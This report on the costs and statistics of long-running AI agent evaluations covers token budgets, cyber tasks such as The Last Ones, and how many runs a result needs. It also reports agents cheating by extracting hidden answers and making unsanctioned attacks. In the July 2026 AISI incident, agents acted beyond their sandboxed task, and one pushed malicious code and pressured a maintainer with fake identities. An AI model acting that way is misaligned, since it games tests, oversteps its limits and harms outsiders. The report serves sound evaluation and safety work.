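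Token use and cost also vary between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, while for GPT-5 the difference was under 500,000. The agents' predictions of their own token use were systematically too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use.

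The number of tokens used per hour of human work may also change as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six sets of tasks, newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. But the newer models also solved harder tasks, which may need more tokens. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) separates two reasons an AI system may use more compute. It may complete larger tasks, or it may use more compute for each hour of human work it replaces. Greenblatt expects that doubling the time horizon will at first cost about twice as much, and then increasingly more. If he is right, a fixed price per human hour will underestimate the cost of tests at the limit of what a model can do.

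### What long runs have cost

MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, provides some of the clearest published cost figures. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent has not seen. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. Epoch AI and METR believe the task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

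At the rates the two cyber runs paid, 80 cents to $2.30 per million tokens, $251 would buy roughly 110 to 310 million tokens, so a week of human work may not always need billions. The estimate is crude because the share of cached input may have been different. AISI expects the minimum to shift in fields where agents can compress the work more easily, and rebuilding a program with a known correct output may be one of them.

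Other MirrorCode runs have used far more. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, with the AI working for 19 days without human help. Many other software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. The 19-day run cost under $6 an hour and the 14-hour run about $18 an hour, so a run's length does not reliably predict its cost.

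The current MirrorCode leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for each run. Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times, so testing one model takes 90 runs. The total would be about $22,600 at $251 per run and $234,000 at $2,600 per run. The actual total depends on how many runs end early, and failed runs can be among the longest.

Li and colleagues estimated average costs of $3.90 to $89.90 per run from token counts and public prices. They priced all input at the full rate, with no caching discount, so that they could compare the models consistently. An institute that used caching would probably have paid much less. Tasks that involved writing fast GPU code cost the most on average, and puzzles cost the least.

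A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if its runs are long or unsuccessful. In one comparison of three models in *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token but the highest cost per success. Its total cost for all runs, divided by the number that succeeded, was $93.30, compared with $18.90 and $11.20 for the other two. More reasoning can also lower costs. When GPT-6 Astra used more reasoning effort, its median output per turn rose from 90 to 122 tokens, but its average cost per attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00.

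Some long projects use few tokens because the agent spends most of its time waiting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent ten weeks designing and testing neural networks. About 90% of that time went on training or on waiting for processors. The project took about 2,400 GPU-hours but only tens of millions of tokens. The researchers estimated the token count from their budget because they had not logged it systematically. At the rates of the two cyber runs, that many tokens would cost perhaps $10 to $200. The processors were a separate expense that no formula based on the length of the agent's record would have predicted.

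## How the compute limit changes what a test finds

The simplest way to make a long test cheaper is to lower the token budget, but a model may then fail a task it would have completed with more tokens. For example, every completed run of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, took at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run after 10 million, it would have recorded no completions and could easily have concluded that no model was capable of the attack.

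### The capability curve

A capability curve shows a model's measured success as a function of the token budget. Let T be the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed on a given run, and treat T as infinite if the agent would never succeed. With a budget of B tokens, the run succeeds if T is no greater than B. The curve is therefore

C(B) = P(T ≤ B)

where P is the probability over all runs and tasks in the test.

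Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and succeeds six times, after 3, 4, 9, 14, 22 and 38 million tokens. Its success rate is 0% at a budget of 2.5 million, 30% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. One set of runs is enough to plot the success rate at every budget up to the limit, because each run's log records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way with a smaller budget, which may be wrong if it rations its tokens to fit its budget.

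The other four runs show only that T was more than 50 million. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year study, medical researchers know only that he survived for at least five years, and they would underestimate survival if they counted him as having died on the last day. A tester who treats a stopped run as proof that the model can't do the task similarly risks underestimating the model. If the curve is still rising at the limit, AISI regards the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

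Some runs fail before they use up their compute budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When they told agents whether each answer was right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, had used up their budget, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. A larger budget might have allowed some of the failed TerminalBench runs to succeed, but it would probably have made little difference to the other failures. Scores alone don't show which failed runs had used up their budget, so a tester needs to record why each run ended.

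Many published results omit even the compute limit. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources that report scores or test conditions for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' announcements and public leaderboards. Forty-two reported no token budget, and 57 reported no limit on cost.

### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep budgets small. Many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the agent's loop.

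Larger token budgets helped both older and newer models, but they helped the newer ones more. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allow. Agents failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million.

AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 95 million tokens to reach 35% and about 650 million to reach 50%, so the last few points of a capability estimate can take more tokens than all the earlier ones.

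Single runs were still fairly cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI says it had enough runs to demonstrate the effect but too few to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. The biggest doubt was whether the result applied outside cybersecurity, since METR's results suggested it might not hold for all software tasks.

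### The Last Ones

The tasks in the March study test separate skills, while The Last Ones, a simulated network, requires an agent to combine many of them in one 32-step attack. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports tests of seven language models on this network and a second one. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens reportedly improved results by up to 59%.

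Claude Opus 4.6 had the best run in that study, with 22 steps. Its worst run reached 11 and its average was 15.6, according to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a software consultant's blog post. If the 59% is a relative gain and refers to this model, it averaged about 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about six more with ten times the tokens. Later steps also take longer. The blog post equates the 22 steps, 69% of the total, with about 6 of the 14 hours it lists for the expert, or 43%. A curve that plots steps may therefore understate how much more work the model did with the extra tokens.

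According to the blog, the 22-step run cost about $80 and took around ten hours. McFadyen and colleagues also list about $80 for the study, but in a column for cost limits, and they give no duration. The price is plausible because AISI's most expensive 50-million-token runs cost just under $60. The ten-hour figure is less certain. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network, 100 million tokens would take about 21 hours, though speeds differ between models and providers.

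Agents have since become much better at The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first completions, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and within weeks AISI reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten runs within 100 million tokens.

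Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar results. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and for 6 of 10 the range is about 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

In April, AISI found that models were still progressing at 100 million tokens and expected them to get further with a larger budget. However, the number of runs changes along its curves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so part of any jump after 10 million may come from the smaller sample.

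McFadyen and colleagues later analysed five models' results and found that three were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but its average was high and it had few steps left to gain. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model can't do the remaining steps or that few steps remain.

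### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested how far the effect extends beyond cybersecurity by running six models on five other benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. Anthropic and OpenAI each supplied three successive releases, from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Each model used the same simple scaffold and made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, and the run ended after a correct one. In the other, the agent received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

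The table shows the average gain from the highest limit in common use to the limit in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
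| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The highest limits for the two software benchmarks were already nearly sufficient, so raising them added little. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rose by nearly 12 points. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks.

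AISI's July summary of this research gives a much larger gain for software, about 25%, because it starts from 1 million tokens. Both figures can be right. A tester who allows 1 million tokens will miss much of what these models can do, while one who matches the largest token budget used by a public leaderboard will miss very little. Anyone who quotes a gain from extra compute needs to give both the starting and final budgets.

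McFadyen and colleagues also used existing AISI data from The Last Ones and from 71 shorter cyber tasks, and checked whether each model's curve had levelled off. They counted a curve as still rising if its slope over the final doubling of the budget was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so the final doubling had to add only about 0.3 points. By this measure, the curves for all ten models on the 71 cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, as were those for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million.

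This standard is easy to meet. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough, and with FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one is enough. A curve that counts as rising by this standard is therefore good evidence that the budget has cut off some successes, but weak evidence that it has cut off many. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets, the smallest budgets beyond which a model's results stop improving. These will depend partly on how large an improvement the institute is willing to ignore.

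Newer models improved mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more consistently. The share of tasks that a model solved in at least two runs rose with newer releases on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. The Last Ones was left out because it is a single task. On the 71 cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the increase was mostly on harder tasks. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

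### A faster trend at a larger budget

If newer models gain more from extra tokens, a low limit makes progress look slower than it is. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, frontier models' 80% time horizon rose from 2 hours to 14, and the growth trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

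Even the slower of these trends is much faster than AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, which also used 2.5 million tokens. The newer comparison covers only the past year and includes GPT-5.5, which had exceeded the earlier trend, so the choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Making the February estimate 60% steeper would be a mistake.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. It appears to be extrapolated beyond the tasks in the set, since the longest task AISI had in May took an expert 12 hours. In May the institute could not calculate a horizon without its usual token limit. For the July estimates it used a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme curves and so can produce an estimate even when a model completes nearly every task. A different penalty might have produced a noticeably different number of hours.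 The evidence that the horizon rises with the budget is much stronger, because agents solved tasks at 50 million tokens that they had failed with fewer.

AISI also reports that the gap between newer and older models widens as the budget grows. The frontier's lead over the recent model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio between their horizons grew only from 3 to 3.5. Because doubling times depend on ratios, the wider gap in hours is not in itself evidence of faster growth, and the steeper trend across several models is better evidence.

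AISI has kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running series because it makes results measurable and comparable over time. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most a model can do. Estimating current risk requires a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing successive models across the same wide range of budgets, which would serve both purposes but use more compute.

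### One long run or several short ones

A tester can use 100 million tokens for one long run or divide them among ten short ones. In a long run, the agent can build on its earlier work and correct mistakes. Short runs let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad approach.

If each run has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

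1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 30% chance of success, four runs have a 76% chance of at least one success. But the chance per run depends on how many tokens the run gets. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would probably all fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs at the same total token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. The gain was 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and under 3 on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Each run has to be long enough to do the work before a second one is useful. Ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but at between 23 million and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

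Newer models benefited less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. In *When Agents Slow Down*, agents working on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first but then slowed, and eventually did worse than if they had spent the same tokens on independent attempts. Human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. FrontierMath problems have definite answers and open-ended tasks don't, which may be why a long run still helped the newest models on FrontierMath. A tester who doesn't know which pattern applies would be wise to try both one long run and several short ones.

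The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues counts ten short runs as a success if any one of them succeeds. This suits an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in worked, much better than a patient, who may be unable to tell which of ten different answers to a medical question is right.

### Where extra tokens add little

HealthBench is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It consists of medical conversations, which a grader model marks against criteria written by physicians. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget more than 600-fold, to 10 million, added 0.3 points.

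AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, the agents had no tools and no obvious way to test a medical answer. The results for Humanity's Last Exam partly support this explanation, because the larger budget added 15.5 points when agents learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not.

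But agents with no tools or feedback still gained a substantial 8.3 points, so the lack of a check can't be the whole explanation. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench may depend mostly on what a model already knows, that its grader may not reward further improvement, or that the scaffold may not suit it. They don't rule out that more compute could raise HealthBench scores. When they allowed several answers, the share of HealthBench runs that passed a threshold score rose by 14 points, mostly within the first three answers.

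That gain also depends on a generous scoring rule. Because a run keeps its best score, the capability curve can level off but never fall, even if the agent later abandons a good answer for a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues also analyzed the runs without feedback by counting only the first or last answer. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A user who takes the final answer may therefore get less from a long run than the curve suggests.

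A flat HealthBench curve does not justify a small compute budget for every biological or medical test. An agent that designs a piece of DNA with software tools can check parts of its work, which an agent giving advice in a conversation usually can't do. Work in cyber tests is among the easiest to check, because an exploit either works or fails.

### Skill or spending

If success keeps rising with the budget, a score achieved with a very large budget might reflect the tester's spending more than the model's skill. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the benchmark CORE-Bench, notes that agents can often reach high accuracy by using more compute, so it reports tokens and cost alongside accuracy. Several agents had high scores, and the token and cost figures showed that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its score more efficiently than the others.

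However, spending more does not reliably produce a better result. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and scaffold. In one scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 45.8% at a total cost of $326, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.5% at a cost of $1,164. This compares different models, so it doesn't show how either would score with a larger budget. The Last Ones is more direct evidence, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's results there levelled off as spending increased, well before it completed the attack.

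The objection is stronger as a claim about practical importance, since a model is less of a threat if using it to break into a network is very expensive. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* argues that a human expert would complete The Last Ones for less. It estimates that each run by Claude Mythos Preview cost about $880 and that, with 3 of 10 runs succeeding, each success cost $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours.

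The blog's cost estimate for Claude Mythos Preview looks too high. It multiplies the $80 cost of the Claude Opus 4.6 run by five for the difference in price, which gives $400, and then more than doubles that because it assumes the harder steps took more tokens. But AISI limited both models to 100 million tokens per run. If the mix of input and output was similar, a run by Claude Mythos Preview cost at most about $400, and a success at most about $1,330. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, which would lower the cost per success to about $670. AISI estimates that the expert would need 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at the blog's hourly rates. On these figures, the model was already cheaper than the expert in April 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed the harder Zero Energy exercise in every run, at a median cost of $168.

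A few hundred dollars' worth of tokens is a small expense for a criminal group and a trivial one for a hostile state, so a test that stops at $10 would be a poor guide to what either could do. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at both large and small budgets matter, because large budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve and small ones show how accessible the same ability is to people with little money. AISI adds that as token prices fall, abilities that are too expensive for most people today will become affordable.

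Irregular's preferred measure, cost per success, includes the cost of failed runs and directly addresses the objection. It is high when the budget is very small, because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI found this pattern in its own difficult tasks and in Irregular's. An attacker who wants value for money would stop near the lowest point, but a state that cares more about one target than about the price might go well beyond it. A security institute that tests only up to the lowest point would then underestimate the state, which is the more dangerous attacker.

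## Repeated runs, grading, task building and security

An agent's results vary between runs, so a tester usually has to run the same task several times. The number of runs depends on how precise the estimate of its performance has to be.

### How many runs

When Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, its true success rate could have been far from 30%. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which they calculate by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For a success rate, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

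(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 11% to 60%. The range of 7% to 65% given earlier for the same result comes from an exact method, which is more cautious.

Extra runs narrow the interval slowly. At the same observed rate of 30%, 40 runs give an interval of 18% to 45%, and 100 runs give 22% to 40%. The median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network was $168. At that price, ten runs cost $1,680 and 100 cost $16,800.

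Comparing two models takes even more runs. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. If it and the older version were equally capable, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 42 runs of each model. Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% takes about 356 runs of each, or roughly $120,000 in total at $168 per run.

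Many capability tests don't need this precision. A single genuine success shows that a model can complete a task, and a government deciding whether to warn companies about a new kind of attack may not care whether the success rate is 30% or 40%.

### Rare behaviour

Behaviour tests are different because a few clean runs prove very little. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

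n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For small values of p, this is about 3 divided by p.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 29 | $4,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $503,000 |

GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulation were easy to find because they occurred in 29.2% of runs. A test with only 12 runs, the number AISI gave each of the Astra models on Zero Energy, would probably miss behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. Such behaviour could still matter a great deal, because a company that starts 100,000 agent runs a day would see it 1,000 times a day. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage in its 297 scenarios, but if each scenario was run once, that result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%.

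Seeing a behaviour once is also much easier than measuring how often it occurs. One case in 299 runs gives a Wilson interval of 0.06% to 1.9%, a thirtyfold range. To have an 80% chance of detecting that retraining had halved the rate of a behaviour from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 4,700 runs of each version of the model. At $168 per run, this would cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $2,000 for the 12 runs on Zero Energy.

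Some behaviour is too rare to look for by repeating runs. Anthropic searched its existing records of 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, and no public institute could afford to buy 141,000 long runs to look for something so rare. The rate does not measure how readily the models would attack a real target, because the incidents depended on a configuration error in a test environment that should have been sealed.

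### Grading and reading transcripts

All these calculations depend on the tester being able to tell a success from a failure. On a well-defined task, a program can check the result using almost no resources, but it may not detect how the agent reached that result.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

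| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those runs as successes gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

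Counting runs where the model cheated as failures seems the most defensible choice for measuring what it can do when it follows the rules. The resulting estimate may still be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. It may also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, since each missed case would count as a success. A security institute has another reason to examine these runs closely, because extracting hidden information from a test system is itself a relevant skill, although it isn't evidence that the model can do 270 hours of software development.

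METR concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, but it based this on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. To settle which figure to use, somebody had to examine the transcripts, which are the full records of the agent's text, actions and tool outputs. More runs of the same tasks would not have resolved the question.

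AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early study of 6,390 transcripts from agents based on nine models attempting 71 cyber tasks, or ten runs per model on each task. The researchers examined the length and composition of the agents' messages and looked for causes of failure that had little to do with ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up on difficult tasks, and two issued a tool command in fewer than half of their turns, although the scaffold's instructions required one in every turn.

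These failures can change a capability estimate considerably. If an agent refuses 10% of attempts and succeeds in 27% of all attempts, it succeeds in 30% of those it makes. If a provider's filter stops 30% of an agent's attempts and the agent succeeds in 21% of all attempts, it also succeeds in 30% of those that aren't stopped. A criminal who got around the filter would have an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, not 21%.

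Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. A 90,000-word transcript takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so one person would need more than two years to read a tenth of the 6,390 at that length. Institutes therefore use language models to search transcripts and have people check the results. AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool for this, and has published a seven-step method for using it. CAISI built its own tool to search past evaluations for cheating.

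Transluce, which makes a similar tool called Docent, says a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier for new input, a model could read a 300,000-token transcript for $1.50, and 6,390 of them for about $9,600. Reading a transcript is cheaper than running the agent because the reviewing model can read the text once, while the agent rereads its record at every step. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, at 73.1 million tokens, added 1,000 tokens per step, and the scaffold summarised the record whenever it reached 130,000 tokens, the run would have had about 1,100 steps and produced 1.1 million tokens of new text. Reading that text once would cost less than $6, compared with $168 for the run.

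The people who check the results cost more. If the reviewing model wrongly flags 2% of 6,390 transcripts, staff have 128 false alarms to examine, and each takes an hour or more if they need to follow a long chain of events. A reviewing model that misses real cases increases the number of runs needed. If it catches only half of them, a study needs 598 runs instead of 299 for a 95% chance of finding behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. AISI has published a statistical method for assessing how reliable reviewing models are, but it requires a sample of human judgements, which takes more staff time.

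### Building tasks and timing people

Repeated runs cannot make up for having too few tasks. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. At METR's usual six runs per task, those five tasks produce 30 runs.

How much information the 30 runs contain depends on how similar the results on a given task are. The GPT-5 agent's results on two-hour tasks, described earlier, fell into roughly equal groups of constant success, constant failure and mixed results. If the mixed group had a success rate of 50%, the correlation between two runs on the same task would be about 0.67. With k tasks, m runs on each and a correlation of r, the runs contain as much information about tasks of that length in general as

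km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

runs on separate tasks. If the same pattern holds for tasks of 16 hours or more, METR's 30 runs are worth about seven. Even an unlimited number of runs on the five tasks would be worth no more than 7.5, so a larger compute budget can't solve the problem, though the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update may help.

A time horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and timing people is slow. Of the 31 tasks in the same set that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. METR relies on estimates for the other 26. If all the estimates for long tasks were double the true times, a model's measured horizon in that range would also be about double its true value.

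Measured times can also depend heavily on one person's result. Suppose three people complete a task in 10, 16 and 40 hours, which gives a geometric mean of 18.6 hours. If the slowest person had given up after two days, METR would have only the two successful times and the mean would fall to 12.6 hours, though the tester would still have to pay all three people.

At the expert rates in the blog post on The Last Ones, about $125 to $188 an hour, the cost of timing people on long tasks can be roughly estimated. If a tester wants three timed successes on a 16-hour task, and half of all attempts fail after about 16 hours, it has to pay for six attempts, or 96 hours of work. That would cost $12,000 to $18,000. A 40-hour task would cost $30,000 to $45,000. On the same assumptions, timing the 26 tasks whose lengths METR estimated would cost at least $156,000, even if none took longer than eight hours.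 By comparison, six runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $1,000.

Somebody also has to build the task, write the program that checks the answer and make sure that a solution exists. AISI reported in 2024 that its first sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours" of staff time. Zero Energy took five months to build. If four people worked on it full time, at an assumed employment cost of $130,000 a year each, it cost about $217,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,300 runs at $168 each.

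An institute can use the same task and the same human times for every model it tests. A cost of $217,000 works out to about $11,000 per model over 20 models, but $72,000 per model over three. Rapid progress makes each test more expensive because a task may become too easy after only a few models have tried it, as Zero Energy already is for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

Errors in building a task can also make it dangerous. In July 2026 AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents worked inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from AISI's other systems. They had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

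On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It later identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

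Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each, and nine runs without such an action are still compatible with a rate of up to 28%.

Even the figures for the first two models are less certain than a standard confidence interval suggests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity. All the formulas above assume that runs do not affect one another, so testers have to keep agents apart for statistical reasons as well as security.

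AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to use it against outsiders. AISI's monitoring was general and detected the traffic only afterwards. Correcting the instructions would not have been enough to prevent this, because in some runs an agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

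### What the security changes cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most testing about nine weeks later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026). By then it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre. At the same assumed employment cost, ten people working on them for the whole nine weeks would have cost about $225,000.

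The restrictions also add work to every new test. AISI now has to justify internet access each time, which used to be standard in cyber tests. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary practices in which US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted connections, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Staff have to decide which connections a task needs and may have to supply copies of software that an agent would otherwise download. A restricted agent may also do worse than an attacker with full internet access, so the test could understate the threat.

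Live monitoring makes every run more expensive. If a second model reads each new part of the record once, it would add less than $6 to a Zero Energy run, about the same as reviewing the transcript afterwards. If the monitor rereads the whole record at every step, its tokens could cost nearly as much as the agent's. Checking actions in time to block them also slows the run. A three-second check at each of 1,100 steps would add almost an hour to GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours.

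False alarms are a bigger problem on long tasks. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If such a monitor raised a false alarm at one step in 1,000, about a third of 1,100-step runs would finish without one. The institute would have to repeat the rest or have someone on call day and night to decide whether each interrupted run could continue. At one false alarm in 100,000 steps, about 99% of the runs would finish without interruption.

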